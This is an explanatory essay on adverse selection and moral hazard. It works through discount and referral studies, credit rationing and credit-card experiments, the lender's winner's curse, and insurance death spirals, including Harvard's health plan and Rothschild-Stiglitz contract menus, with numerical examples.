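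Randomization made the two groups of recipients alike on average, so the price must have caused any difference in who responded. But recipients chose whether to buy, so the buyers in the two groups could still differ. Comparing the buyers' later purchases therefore mixes selection, meaning differences in who bought, with any effect the discount had on how the same person bought later. To separate the two, the researchers needed data on the buyers from before the experiment.

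The company had purchase histories for its established customers, and these show selection directly, because the deeper discount drew less active buyers. They had placed 4.7 earlier orders on average, compared with 5.6 among the other buyers, and more time had passed since their last order. They later bought 10.8 per cent fewer items, but after Anderson and Simester adjusted for purchase history, the difference was 1.4 per cent and not statistically significant. Some customers may also have stocked up at the low prices, but the estimated effect was only about 2.5 per cent and also not statistically significant.

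Selection explains much less of the fall in the *price* of the items they bought later. Accounting for purchase history reduced this gap only from $12.55 to $10.75 an item. The fall was largest, at about 15 per cent, among people who used to buy expensive items, and they also became more likely to buy at sale prices. The deep discount seems to have had a treatment effect, making some of the company's better customers more interested in bargains.

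Anderson and Simester attribute the good result among new customers to learning. In their account, a low price gives people who know little about a company a reason to expect good quality or good prices in future, while people with several earlier orders already know what to expect. If this is right, the discount should also help with the established customers who know the company least. Among those with only one or two earlier orders and no recent one, buyers at the deeper discount later bought 30 per cent more items than buyers at the smaller discount. In the other groups, buyers at the deeper discount bought 5 to 7 per cent fewer.

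The catalogues for new customers were much shorter than the one for established customers, which might also have affected the results. However, the company had also sent the longer catalogue to 8,761 people who had asked for one but never bought anything. In this group too, buyers at the deeper discount later bought more items, an average of 3.3 compared with 3.0. The evidence is weak, because fewer than 50 people bought from each version. The buyers at the deeper discount also spent about 18 per cent less in total because their items were so much cheaper, so customers who buy more items are not always more valuable.

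The company had no earlier records for new customers, so Anderson and Simester could not measure selection among them. The deeper discount may have attracted less promising customers, but their good first experience may have more than offset that. Both versions of the catalogue had sale prices, so the experiments, unlike Lewis's study, do not compare a discount with full price. They also measure purchases, not profit, which matters when a company sells goods at 60 per cent off.

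### Customers who come through friends, searches and rewards

How people hear about a product can also affect who comes. *The Impact of Marketing-Induced Versus Word-of-Mouth Customer Acquisition* (Villanueva, Yoo and Hanssens, 2018; first published in 2008) compared the customers of a web-hosting company. Those who came through marketing added more value in the short term, but those who came through word of mouth stayed longer and brought in more new customers. A marketing manager judged on results after a few months would therefore tend to favour the wrong channel.

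Companies can try to pay for word of mouth through referral programmes, in which the agent is an existing customer who receives a reward for each new one. Schmitt, Skiera and Van den Bulte (2011), in *Referral Programs and Customer Value*, studied a German bank that gave a 25-euro shopping voucher for each new customer, regardless of how long the newcomer stayed or how much they deposited. Such a reward gives people a reason to recruit anyone they can. The television-recorder company TiVo ended its referral programme after frequent abuse.

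The bank's programme nevertheless brought in good customers. Schmitt and colleagues compared 5,181 people who joined through it in 2006 with 4,633 who joined in other ways, and followed them until September 2008. After adjusting for age, sex, marital status and month of joining, they found referred customers earned the bank 7.6 cents a day more, about 25 per cent above the average for the others. This advantage shrank over time and would have disappeared after about 29 months. Referred customers were also about 18 per cent less likely to leave at any given time, and this difference lasted. But few customers of either kind left, so after 33 months the bank still had 82 per cent of referred customers and 79 per cent of the others.

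Over six years, a referred customer was worth about 40 euros more than a similar customer who had joined in another way. In a summary for managers, *Do referral programs increase profits?*, the same researchers estimated a return of roughly 60 per cent on the 25-euro reward. They warned that a programme might not work as well elsewhere.

The adjustments matter to a bank that wants to know what kind of people its programme attracts. Referred customers' advantage in daily earnings was 4.5 cents before the adjustments and 7.6 cents after them. Referred customers were younger, and younger customers earned the bank less. Comparing customers of the same age removes this difference, even though the programme may have caused it by attracting younger people. The adjusted figure compares a referred customer with a similar customer from elsewhere, while the unadjusted figure is closer to what the bank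 received.

The good result has two likely causes. The first is selection in the bank's favour. People tend to know others like themselves, so satisfied customers may recommend the bank to people whom it also suits, and the reward may make them feel obliged to choose carefully. The second is a treatment effect, since having a friend at the same bank may make a customer more attached to it. A follow-up by Van den Bulte, Bayer, Skiera and Schmitt supports the second explanation. According to the American Marketing Association's *Maximizing the Benefits of Customer Referrals* (2019), which summarizes the research, referred customers become as likely to leave as anyone else once the person who referred them has left. If they stayed only because they were more loyal by nature, their friend's departure should make no difference.

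Search advertising reaches people who are already looking for something, so it may also select good customers. *Measuring the lifetime value of customers acquired from Google search advertising* (Chan, Wu and Xie, 2011) combined the web traffic and sales records of a small American firm and tracked each customer's repeat purchases, online and offline. Customers who came through Google's search advertisements bought more often than other customers. The Conversation's *Value from Google ads greater than previously thought* reports an average cost of 80 cents a click and an average return of about 10 dollars. The usual method ignores offline sales and later purchases, so it had greatly undervalued these customers. An early measure can therefore make a channel look either worse or better than it is, though results from one small firm are weak evidence about search advertising in general.

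Advertisements that reward people for watching are an obvious candidate for adverse selection. In *Incentivized Advertising*, Chiong, Chen and Yang (2017) studied a mobile game that showed video advertisements for other apps. Some of these rewarded the player for watching, for example with an extra level. The game's publisher earned money only when a player installed the advertised app. In 365,847 showings during May 2016, players installed the advertised app 1,067 times.

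Chiong and colleagues found signs that reward-seekers sought out the rewarded advertisements and were less likely to click on them. But after adjusting for this selection, they estimated that a reward made a given player 27 per cent more likely to install the app. They suggest that receiving a reward makes players view the advertisement more favourably. The estimate relies on the debatable assumption that the volume setting on a player's phone affects whether they seek out rewarded advertisements but has little direct effect on whether they respond. The data end at installation, so an advertiser that pays for each installation cannot tell from this study whether the new users ever opened the app again.

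### What decides whether the newcomers are better or worse

A discount attracts people who expect less from a product, but it also lets them find out whether they like it. Later purchases fall if most of these people were right to expect little, and rise if enough of them like the product more than they expected. This fits the contrast between new and established customers in the catalogue experiments, since established customers had little left to learn.

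Lewis's new customers did worse than those of the catalogue company, and two differences between the businesses may explain why. Lewis points out that people buy newspapers and groceries continuously or often, while catalogue customers waited almost a year between purchases. By then they may have remembered only vaguely that the company was cheap. Newspaper subscribers also had to pay more for the same product, whereas catalogue customers could choose new items, some of them on sale. A low first price is therefore more likely to disappoint people if the same product later becomes more expensive.

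An offer that raises sign-ups by a larger percentage among less valuable customers worsens the mix, but it can still be profitable if it attracts enough extra people. Datta and colleagues calculate that the free trial had to bring in 2.42 times as many customers as the regular offer to produce the same total value. With 20 per cent more direct marketing to customers after they joined, 2.26 times as many would be enough. They did not measure how many customers the trial brought in.

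Anderson and Simester could count the extra customers because they knew how many people had received each version of the catalogue. Among new customers, the deeper discount raised later revenue per thousand catalogues from about $310 to $630 in the original test and from about $240 to $510 in the repeat. Most of the increase came from having more buyers, and the rest came from higher spending per buyer.

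## Loan offers that draw riskier borrowers

A lender hands over money before knowing whether it will be repaid, so one bad borrower can wipe out the interest from several good ones. A shop that attracts a bad customer with a discount has at least made a sale. Lenders usually worry about unattractive offers rather than discounts, because a high interest rate may put off the people most likely to repay.

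### Why a higher rate can earn less

*Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) asks why banks refuse people who are willing to pay more for a loan. A seller with more customers than goods normally raises the price until the two match. Stiglitz and Weiss showed that a bank may lose money by doing this, because the interest rate affects who borrows.

In a simplified example, a lender offers loans of 100 to equal numbers of safe and risky borrowers and cannot tell them apart. A safe borrower's project returns 125 for certain. A risky borrower's project returns 140 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Borrowers have no other assets, so they repay nothing if the project fails, and they take the loan unless they expect to lose money on it.

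| Interest rate | Who borrows | Average repayment | Lender's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Safe and risky | 112.5 | 12.5% |
| 30% | Risky only | 104 | 4% |
| 40% | Risky only | 112 | 12% |

At 25 per cent interest, safe borrowers repay 125 and risky ones repay 125 four times out of five, or 100 on average. At 30 per cent, safe borrowers would owe 130 on projects that return 125, so they drop out. The lender then collects 130 from only four out of five risky borrowers. Even at 40 per cent, the most a risky project can pay, the lender earns slightly less than it did at 25. A manager rewarded for the average rate on new loans would look better after moving from 25 to 30 per cent, although the lender's return would fall by two-thirds.

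Safe borrowers leave first because they always pay the interest, while risky borrowers pay it only when their projects succeed. An extra point of interest costs a safe borrower 1 and a risky borrower 0.8 on average. At 25 per cent interest, the safe borrower makes no profit, while the risky one still expects to make 12, even though the risky project returns less on average.

Suppose the lender has 200 applicants and enough money for 120 loans. It charges 25 per cent and turns 80 people away. If one of them offers to pay 30 or 40 per cent, the lender should refuse, because only a risky borrower would make that offer. Stiglitz and Weiss call this *credit rationing*, where some applicants get loans, others who look the same do not, and those refused cannot get one by offering more. If the lender raises more money, it makes more loans at the same rate until every applicant has one.

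The general model has many projects with the same average return but different amounts of risk. A borrower keeps what is left after repayment and can lose no more than the collateral, so riskier projects are worth more to borrowers. At any given interest rate, people therefore borrow only for projects above a certain level of risk, and that level rises with the rate. The lender never receives more than the agreed repayment but bears the losses, so riskier loans are worth less to the lender.

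A small rise in the rate then has a treatment part and a selection part. For a loan of 1, the change in the lender's average return for each unit rise in the rate is

*q* − *m* × (ρ₀ − ρ̄)

Here *q* is the share of borrowers who repay in full, *m* is the fraction of borrowers who leave for each unit rise in the rate, ρ₀ is the lender's return on its safest loans, and ρ̄ is its average return. If 90 per cent of borrowers repay in full and the safest loans return 10 percentage points more than the average loan, raising the rate increases the lender's average return as long as fewer than 9 per cent of borrowers leave for each percentage-point rise.

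Higher interest rates can also cause moral hazard. Suppose a borrower takes a loan of 100 and can choose between a project that returns 130 for certain and one that returns 135 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. At 10 per cent interest, each leaves the borrower with 20 on average. At any higher rate, the borrower does better with the risky project, so just above 10 per cent the lender's expected return drops to a loss of about 12 per cent. Even at a rate of 35 per cent, the lender earns only 8 per cent on average.

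### How far the theory reaches

Stiglitz and Weiss said only that rationing "may occur", and the two-borrower example makes it look more likely than it is, because the risky project is also worse on average. If the risky project instead returned 156.25 with probability 0.8, its average return would equal the safe project's. The lender's return would still drop sharply when the interest rate rose just above 25 per cent, but it would pass 12.5 per cent again at a rate of about 41 per cent and reach 25 per cent at a rate of about 56 per cent.

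Stiglitz and Weiss show that competing lenders may then charge two rates. With 100 safe and 100 risky borrowers and enough money for 150 loans, lenders could make 100 loans at 25 per cent, 50 to safe borrowers and 50 to risky ones. The 50 risky borrowers who were refused would borrow at about 41 per cent. Lenders earn 12.5 per cent at both rates, and 50 safe borrowers get no loan because they cannot afford the higher rate.

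The result also depends on the form of finance. *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz, 1995) reports that later economists found no rationing in the 1981 model if entrepreneurs could sell shares in their projects. An investor who owns a share gains from good outcomes and loses from bad ones, so two projects with the same average return are equally attractive. Other models produce rationing in share markets too, and someone who needs a credit card has no shares to sell. Asking for more collateral may not solve the problem either, because the people who can pledge the most may be the most willing to take risks.

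A higher rate can also drive out risky borrowers first. Karlan and Zinman show that this happens in their model if defaulting after a failure leaves the borrower worse off than repaying would. Something similar happens in the first example if borrowers must repay in full out of savings when a project fails. The risky borrower then drops out at any rate above 12 per cent, while the safe one stays until 25 per cent.

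### Experiments with credit card offers

To test the theory, a lender has to offer different terms to similar people. American credit card issuers have done this by mail on a large scale, and the economist Lawrence Ausubel obtained one major issuer's data on condition that he not name the company. *Credit Solicitations as Market Experiments in the U.S. Credit Card Industry* (Al-Najjar, Besanko and Uchoa, 2003), a business-school case, describes his research. In a typical experiment, the issuer sent offers at different interest rates to hundreds of thousands of people chosen from credit records. Those who responded to higher rates had significantly worse risk profiles than those who responded to lower ones. Over the next 27 months, they also fell behind on payments and went bankrupt significantly more often.

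*The Importance of Adverse Selection in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and Liu, 2010) reports the same pattern in several large randomized trials at another unnamed institution, which sent preapproved card offers, some with worse terms than others. People who accepted the worse offers had poorer credit quality to begin with, and it deteriorated more after they had the card. They were also significantly more likely to default than people who accepted better offers, even after the researchers controlled for the risk traits the lender could see, demographic characteristics and economic setbacks. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that riskier people accept higher rates because they have trouble getting credit elsewhere.

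The poorer credit records are clear evidence of selection, because they date from before anyone had paid interest on the new card. But an issuer can see these records and price the card accordingly. The later defaults could reflect moral hazard as well as hidden traits, because people who accepted worse offers also borrowed on worse terms. Selection at this stage matters more when an issuer cannot correct its prices later, for example because of the US CARD Act's restrictions, which Nelson (2025) studies in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*.

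Profits do not always fall when defaults rise. Stavins (2000), in *Credit Card Borrowing, Delinquency, and Personal Bankruptcy*, compared American card issuers between 1990 and 1999. Issuers with higher interest rates had more loans at least 60 days overdue, as Ausubel's work would suggest, but they did not write off a larger share of their loans, and they earned more net revenue from cards. The issuers chose their own rates, so they may have differed in other ways, and Stavins notes that the economy was strong in this period. Still, her results give no sign that high-rate issuers had raised rates past the point where returns start to fall.

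### Separating selection from moral hazard in South Africa

Karlan and Zinman designed an experiment to find out whether high rates attract worse borrowers or make borrowers behave worse. They worked with a South African company that typically lent at about 200 per cent a year to working people who could not borrow from banks. The median loan was about 150 dollars, roughly a third of the borrower's monthly income, and most loans lasted four months.

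In 2003 the company wrote to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment records. Each letter offered a randomly chosen interest rate between 3.25 per cent a month and the client's usual rate, which was 11.75 per cent for most clients. About 5,000 people applied, and the company approved 4,348. Loan officers decided whom to approve, and for how much, without regard to the experimental rates. After they decided, a computer revealed the *contract rate*, the rate the borrower would pay. It was lower than the *offer rate* in the letter for 41 per cent of borrowers and the same for the rest.

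This makes two separate comparisons possible:

- **Selection.** Some borrowers accepted a high offer and others a low one, but all then received the same low contract rate. They faced the same terms, so any difference in repayment must come from who accepted.
- **Moral hazard.** Some borrowers accepted a high offer and had to pay it, while others accepted the same high offer and then received a lower rate. They responded to the same letter, so any difference must come from the rate they paid.

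After the borrowers had signed, the company also told a randomly chosen 47 per cent that they would keep their contract rate on any new loans for a year if they repaid on time. This gave them an extra reason to repay and could not have affected who applied. The surprise terms appear to have stayed secret until after signing, since neither applications nor approvals were related to the rates revealed later.

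The table gives the estimated effects on three measures of default, in percentage points. A loan was usually "in collection" once the borrower was three or more months behind.

| | Share of debt overdue | Share of months in arrears | Loans in collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9% | 22% | 12% |
| Offer rate one point a month higher | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Contract rate one point a month higher | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
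| Promise of the same rate on future loans | −1.9 | −2.8 | −2.5 |

The promise about future loans reduced default by 13 to 21 per cent of its average level, from which Karlan and Zinman roughly estimate that moral hazard accounts for that share of default. The offer rate's effect, which measures selection, was positive in every version of the analysis but never statistically significant.

The results leave open whether high rates change borrowers' behaviour, attract worse borrowers, or both. The strong evidence for moral hazard comes almost entirely from the promise about future loans. The evidence for an effect of the contract rate is hardly stronger than for the offer rate, with one marginally significant result out of eight. If the estimated selection effect held across the whole range of offers to a high-risk client, the highest offer would put about 6 percentage points more loans into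 collection than the lowest, which is half the average share in collection. The experiment was not precise enough to distinguish an effect of this size from zero.

The sample may also have understated selection because everyone in it had borrowed before and repaid well. The company had therefore already weeded out many of the people whom a high rate might attract. Among its ordinary clients, first-time borrowers defaulted about twice as often as repeat borrowers. The company also sent 8,000 letters to strangers on bought mailing lists, but received only three responses. Repayment data exist only for applicants whom the loan officers approved.

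The offer rate can attract people with riskier prospects as well as people who expect to put more or less effort into repaying. Karlan and Zinman note that these effects could partly cancel, so the total could be small even if either effect is larger. Their results are therefore compatible with the selection in the card trials, where issuers were recruiting new cardholders. Neither set of experiments establishes Stiglitz and Weiss's stronger claim that a lender's return falls when it raises its rate.

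### The applicants whom other lenders refused

In all these cases borrowers sort themselves by deciding which terms to accept. A lender's pool can also get worse because of what other lenders do, even if borrowers have no private information about their own risk. People whom one bank refuses can apply to the next, so a lender ends up with a disproportionate number of applicants its rivals rejected. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

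In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and 900 of them would repay. The bank's test passes 80 per cent of those who would repay and 30 per cent of those who would not. The bank therefore approves 720 good borrowers and 30 bad ones, so 4 per cent of its loans go bad. It refuses 180 good applicants and 70 bad ones, who all then apply to a second bank.

The second bank sees only applicants the first bank refused. Its test is equally accurate, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first bank's. It approves 144 good borrowers and 21 bad ones, so 13 per cent of its loans go bad. A third bank, with another equally accurate and independent test, sees only applicants the first two refused. About one in three of its loans goes bad. A loan officer rewarded for approvals would see nothing wrong at any of these banks. In practice, people start at different banks, so every bank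 gets some applicants whom others have refused.

*The winner's curse in banking* presents the first empirical evidence of this effect and describes how lenders can reduce it by using common filters such as commercial credit scores. In the example, a second bank that used the first bank's test would also refuse all 250 rejected applicants. It would avoid the 70 bad ones, but the 180 good ones would get no loan from either bank.

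The damage can also build up over time. *A Dynamic Theory of Lending Standards* (Fishman, Parker and Straub, 2020) models banks that choose whether to pay for screening. When one bank screens more strictly, the pool of future borrowers gets worse for every bank, which gives the others more reason to screen strictly too. A downturn in lending can therefore last longer than its original cause.

More competition may not help borrowers in such a market. A research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago reports that in American car loans to high-risk borrowers, more competition is associated with higher prices. The lenders appear to screen borrowers separately, although screening together would be cheaper. The link between competition and prices is a correlation, and high prices may also attract more lenders.

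### Lenders that make the same mistakes

A shared credit score protects a bank from applicants its rivals have rejected, but lenders that rely on similar data or software will also misjudge the same people. *Credit Markets with New Screening Technologies* (Farboodi, Kondor and Kurlat, 2026) examines how this affects a whole credit market. Their earlier paper, *Equilibrium Spillover of Big Data* (2025), describes the mechanism.

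In their model, good borrowers repay and bad ones default. Borrowers also vary in *opacity*, which is how hard they are to judge correctly. An opaque borrower need not be hiding anything. Nordqvist (2026), in *Lending models that make similar mistakes can reshape borrowing costs*, gives the example of a young business with genuine but irregular income. Lenders can pay for more precise screening to judge more opaque borrowers correctly. Their mistakes are *nested*, meaning that if one lender misjudges a borrower, every less precise lender does too. Borrowers apply at the lowest rate first and move to a higher one if refused.

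A simplified version with the same 900 good and 100 bad applicants shows why nesting matters. In both groups, opacity is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A basic lender judges every applicant with opacity below 0.5 correctly and every applicant above it wrongly. For a skilled lender, the cutoff is 0.7.

1. The basic lender offers the lowest rate. It accepts 450 good applicants who are easy to judge and 50 bad ones who are hard to judge.
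2. The skilled lender charges more, to cover the cost of its screening. It accepts 180 of the good applicants whom the basic lender refused, and no bad ones. The bad borrowers who could have fooled it have already borrowed at the lower rate.
3. A lender that does no screening takes the remaining 270 good applicants and 50 bad ones. About 16 per cent of them default, so it charges the most.

This reverses the winner's curse for the skilled lender, which benefits from the basic lender's mistakes. In the earlier example, where the two banks' mistakes were unrelated, the second bank ended up with three times the first bank's share of bad loans. The good borrowers who are hardest to judge do worst here, because they pay a rate that covers defaults by borrowers both screening lenders recognized as bad.

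The same three segments appear in the full model, where lenders choose their own precision and rates. Farboodi and colleagues compare this pattern to small-business lending and mortgages, where borrowers with clear finances tend to pay similar, low rates. Nordqvist explains that when mistakes are independent, the model instead produces a fairly smooth range of lenders and rates.

Overlapping mistakes can also raise the average cost of borrowing while lowering the rates charged by lenders at each level of screening skill. Suppose 80 per cent of borrowers pay 10 per cent interest and the others pay 30, an average of 14. If the two rates fall to 9 and 28 but only 60 per cent of borrowers now get the lower one, the average rises to 16.6. A regulator who checked each type of lender separately would see only falling rates. These results come from a theoretical model, and nobody has yet measured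 how much overlapping mistakes add to actual interest rates.

Better screening can help or harm the borrowers who are hardest to assess, depending on which borrowers it makes easier to assess. Farboodi and colleagues consider new lenders that enter after existing lenders have committed their money and technology. If artificial intelligence makes it cheaper to assess the hardest-to-assess borrowers, the new lenders take customers from lenders that do not screen. Those lenders still have money to lend, so they cut their rates, which benefits even the borrowers who stay with them.

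Data-sharing rules such as open banking, which let new lenders see customers' bank records, mainly make it cheaper to judge people who were already fairly easy to judge. In the model, the borrowers who are hardest to judge gain if the sharing covers only the good borrowers who are easiest to judge, and lose if it covers a wider range.

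## How an insurance pool loses its low-cost members, and how contracts can sort them

A lender that raises its rate may lose its safest borrowers, and an insurer that raises its premium may lose its healthiest customers. The average claim then rises, and the insurer may have to raise the premium again.

### Unravelling, round by round

Suppose an insurer offers one health policy to four people. Ann's expected medical costs for the year are $100, Ben's are $200, Cara's are $300 and Dan's are $400. They all dislike risk, so each would pay up to $40 more than their expected costs for the policy. The insurer has to charge everyone the same price and wants to break even.

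1. The insurer charges 250 dollars, the average cost of all four. Ann would pay at most 140 and Ben at most 240, so neither buys. The insurer collects 500 dollars from Cara and Dan and expects to pay out 700.
2. It raises the premium to 350, the average cost of Cara and Dan. Cara would pay at most 340, so she leaves.
3. It raises the premium to 400, which is Dan's own cost. Dan would pay up to 440, so he stays.

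Economists call this *unravelling*, or a *death spiral* when it happens over several years. Each of the four people valued insurance at 40 dollars more than the cost of covering them, yet three end up without it. The average cost of a customer has risen from 250 to 400 dollars, although nobody's health has changed. A manager rewarded for the average premium per policy would appear to have improved it by 60 per cent.

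Fewer people leave the pool if they are willing to pay more above their expected cost. If each person would pay 60 dollars extra instead of 40, Cara would stay at a premium of 350 dollars. If each would pay 110 dollars extra, only Ann would leave, and at 160 dollars extra nobody would.

### Why the marginal customer differs from the average one

Einav, Finkelstein and Cullen (2010), in *Estimating Welfare in Insurance Markets Using Variation in Prices*, describe such a market with three curves. The *demand curve* shows how many people buy at each price. The *average-cost curve* shows what those buyers cost the insurer on average, and the *marginal-cost curve* shows the cost of the people who are only just willing to buy at that price. For the four-person pool, the curves contain these points:

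| People insured | Highest premium they would all pay | Cost of the last person to join | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | $440 | $400 | $400 |
| Dan and Cara | $340 | $300 | $350 |
| Dan, Cara and Ben | $240 | $200 | $300 |
| All four | $140 | $100 | $250 |

The marginal customer, the one closest to leaving, is the buyer who values the policy least. If people value insurance more when they expect more claims, this customer is also the cheapest to insure. At a premium of $340, the marginal customer is Cara, who costs $300 to insure, while the average customer costs $350.

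It is efficient to insure everyone who would pay more than what they cost to insure, which here means all four people. But an insurer that charges a single price has to cover its average cost, and only Dan would pay that much. Under adverse selection, average cost is above marginal cost, so the premium is too high and too few people buy insurance.

To estimate the curves, researchers need prices that vary for reasons unrelated to people's health. Einav and colleagues found such prices at Alcoa, an American aluminium company. In 2004 the heads of its roughly forty business units each chose from a list of prices for the same health plans, so employees in similar jobs paid different amounts. The researchers studied 3,779 salaried employees with family cover who had chosen one of two plans. The main difference was that families on the cheaper plan usually paid the first 500 dollars of their medical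 costs themselves. The more generous plan cost employees between 384 and 659 dollars more a year.

Each 100 dollars added to this price difference reduced the share of employees who chose the better plan by 7 percentage points. It also raised the average extra cost of insuring those who still chose it by about 16 dollars. These employees all had the same plan, so the rise came from who chose it and not from any effect of the plan on their behaviour.

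Einav and colleagues estimated that in a competitive market the better plan would cost employees 463 dollars more than the cheaper one. An employee only just willing to pay this would add about 325 dollars to the insurer's costs. At the efficient price difference of 264 dollars, another 14 per cent of employees would have had the better plan.

The resulting loss was small, about 10 dollars per employee per year, or 3 per cent of the total benefit of efficient pricing. That is about 70 dollars for each employee who went without the better plan. A subsidy large enough to correct the price would have cost society about 45 dollars per employee, because raising public money has costs of its own.

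The estimate of the efficient price assumes that the curves continue in a straight line below 384 dollars, the lowest price anyone faced. Einav and colleagues stress that their figures apply only to Alcoa. Their method takes the available plans as given, so it cannot measure the loss when selection leads insurers to redesign their plans or introduce new ones.

### How Harvard lost its most generous health plan

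*Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) describes how selection eliminated a plan at Harvard University in the 1990s. Harvard offered its employees several health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which restrict the choice of doctors, and a more generous Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan with fewer restrictions. The generous plan's premium for a single person was about 800 dollars a year higher than the average HMO's. Harvard paid most of the difference, so a typical employee paid only about 280 dollars more.

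In 1995, facing a deficit in its benefits budget, Harvard began to contribute the same amount whichever plan an employee chose. The generous plan now cost a single employee about 730 dollars more than an HMO. Two unions, representing about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 full-time employees, did not accept the change until 1996, so their members served as a comparison group. In the first year, the generous plan's share fell by four percentage points among employees who faced the new prices and hardly changed among the others.

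The table follows the employees whose prices changed in 1995. Amounts are in 1995 dollars, and the extra cost is for a middle-income family.

| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the generous plan to a family | $519 | $1,017 | $2,167 |
| The plan's full family premium | $6,395 | $6,238 | $7,251 |
| Share of families in the plan | 25% | 21% | 14% |
| Share of single employees in the plan | 18% | 14% | 9% |

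The people who left the generous plan after 1994 were 46 years old on average, compared with 50 for those who stayed and 41 for those already in an HMO. Cutler and Reber predicted from these ages that the leavers would spend about 5 per cent less on medical care than the stayers, but about 15 per cent more than the average HMO member. The move therefore raised the average cost of both kinds of plan, although nobody had become sicker. An analyst who looked at each plan separately could have mistaken this for a general rise in medical costs.

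The generous plan lost money in 1995, and Blue Cross/Blue Shield raised its premium for 1996 by about 16 per cent in real terms. More people left. This time the insurer compared actual spending and found that those who left had cost an average of 1,893 dollars in 1995, while those who stayed had cost 2,648, or 40 per cent more. The plan lost money again in 1996, and Harvard and the insurer agreed to close it, ending a spiral that had lasted three years.

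Most of the reform's effect on the generous plan came after the first year's departures. An earlier version of the study, Cutler and Reber's *Paying for Health Insurance* (1996), found that selection made the long-run response to the price change three times the short-run response.

Little of this depended on secret information. Harvard knew its employees' ages, and age explained much of the selection. But Harvard did not adjust its contributions for age, so the effect was the same as if it had not known their ages.

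Harvard still saved money, because its insurers cut their premiums in 1995 as they competed for employees who now paid the full price difference between plans, and because the university bargained hard. The savings were 5 to 8 per cent of its previous spending on health insurance. Cutler and Reber estimate the loss to employees from adverse selection at 2 to 4 per cent, so Harvard could in principle have compensated them. However, the savings came mostly out of insurers' profits, so for society as a whole they were a transfer and did not offset the loss from selection.

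### A menu that makes customers reveal their risk

The insurer in the four-person pool could change only the price. An insurer can also change what a policy covers and offer several policies at once. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976) showed in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* how a menu of contracts can make customers reveal their risk through the contract they choose.

Suppose everyone has $150 and may have an accident that costs $100. High-risk people have a 50 per cent chance of an accident and low-risk people a 30 per cent chance. There are equal numbers of each, and insurers cannot tell them apart. Everyone's satisfaction equals the square root of their wealth, so losing a dollar lowers satisfaction more than gaining one raises it, and people will pay to avoid risk.

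Competing insurers offer two contracts. Full cover pays 100 after an accident and costs 50. Partial cover pays 20 and costs 6.

| | Full cover | Partial cover |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth without an accident | 100 | 144 |
| Wealth after an accident | 100 | 64 |
| Average satisfaction of high-risk people | 10 | 10 |
| Average satisfaction of low-risk people | 10 | 10.8 |

Low-risk people choose partial cover. High-risk people are indifferent between the two contracts, but we can assume they choose full cover, because they would prefer it if the partial contract were slightly less generous. Each contract then breaks even, with average payouts of 50 for high-risk customers (half of 100) and 6 for low-risk customers (30 per cent of 20).

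The menu works because each type likes its own contract at least as much as the other. In the textbook chapter *Adverse Selection*, Rasmusen (2005) calls this the *self-selection constraint*. It limits how much cover insurers can offer at the lower rate. If they offered 30 of cover for 9, still a fair price for low-risk people, high-risk people would prefer it to full cover. Insurers would then collect 9 from each high-risk person and pay out 15 on average.

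This limit makes low-risk people worse off. If insurers could recognize them, they could buy full cover for 30 and have 120 whatever happened. They value the partial contract as much as a certain 116.6, and having no insurance as much as a certain 114.4, so they get less than half of the possible benefit. High-risk people gain nothing from the limit, because they pay the full cost of their own cover. Rothschild and Stiglitz point out that if high-risk people admitted their risk, low-risk people would be better off and nobody would be worse off.

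The menu also fails if people can secretly buy several policies. A high-risk person could get full cover for 30 instead of 50 by buying partial cover from five insurers. Rothschild and Stiglitz therefore assume that each customer buys only one policy. They note that many real policies do not pay for losses that another policy covers.

Sorting does not always raise the operator's profit either. In one of Rasmusen's examples, an employer offers two wage contracts that separate able workers from less able ones, but would earn the same profit by offering everyone a flat wage.

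### Why the market may never settle

Now suppose that only one person in ten is high-risk. Full cover for everyone would cost an average of 32 per person, so a new insurer could charge 33 and make a profit. Both types would switch, because high-risk people would have 117 instead of 100, and low-risk people would have a guaranteed 117 instead of a contract worth 116.6.

But a rival could offer 80 of cover for 25. Low-risk people would switch, while high-risk people would keep their full cover. The rival would earn 1 on each low-risk customer, and the first insurer would be left with high-risk customers who pay 33 and cost 50. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that no single contract for both types can survive this kind of competition. When high-risk people are rare enough, the sorting menu cannot survive either, so the market has no *equilibrium* (a set of contracts that no insurer could profitably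 undercut).

This conclusion depends on insurers ignoring how others will react. If the first insurer withdrew its full cover, its high-risk customers would move to the rival's policy, which would then cost 25.6 per customer and lose money at a price of 25. A rival that foresaw this would not offer that policy. Rothschild and Stiglitz discuss the economist Charles Wilson's alternative definition of equilibrium, in which insurers anticipate such withdrawals. An equilibrium then always exists in their simple model, though they doubt that competing firms would think this far ahead.

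Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later changed a different assumption, letting insurers and customers choose what to disclose about the policies they hold. In their version, an equilibrium always exists. Both types buy the same basic policy, and high-risk people also buy a second, undisclosed policy.

Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2021) write in *The IO of selection markets* that most studies of real markets have looked at prices and taken the contracts as given. They suggest that changes to the contracts may matter more but are much harder to study. Health insurers can adjust many things besides the deductible. Cutler and Reber mention that good cancer services attract sicker people and health club memberships attract healthier ones, a difference that also matters to insurers paid by a formula.

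### When the keenest customers cost less

In every example so far, the people who wanted insurance most were also the most expensive to insure. But people also buy insurance because they are cautious, and cautious people may look after themselves better. If caution has a stronger influence on who buys than expected claims do, the insurer gets the advantageous selection that Finkelstein's notes describe.

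Suppose Ann would pay 460 dollars for insurance, Ben 420, Cara 340 and Dan 300, while their costs are still 100, 200, 300 and 400. At a premium of 250, everyone buys and the insurer breaks even. If it raises the premium to 320, only Dan leaves, and the average cost falls to 200. Competition brings the premium back down to 250. Too many people are then insured, because Dan costs 400 dollars to insure but values the policy at only 300. His cost can exceed the policy's value to him if, for instance, insurance leads him to use care he would not pay for himself.

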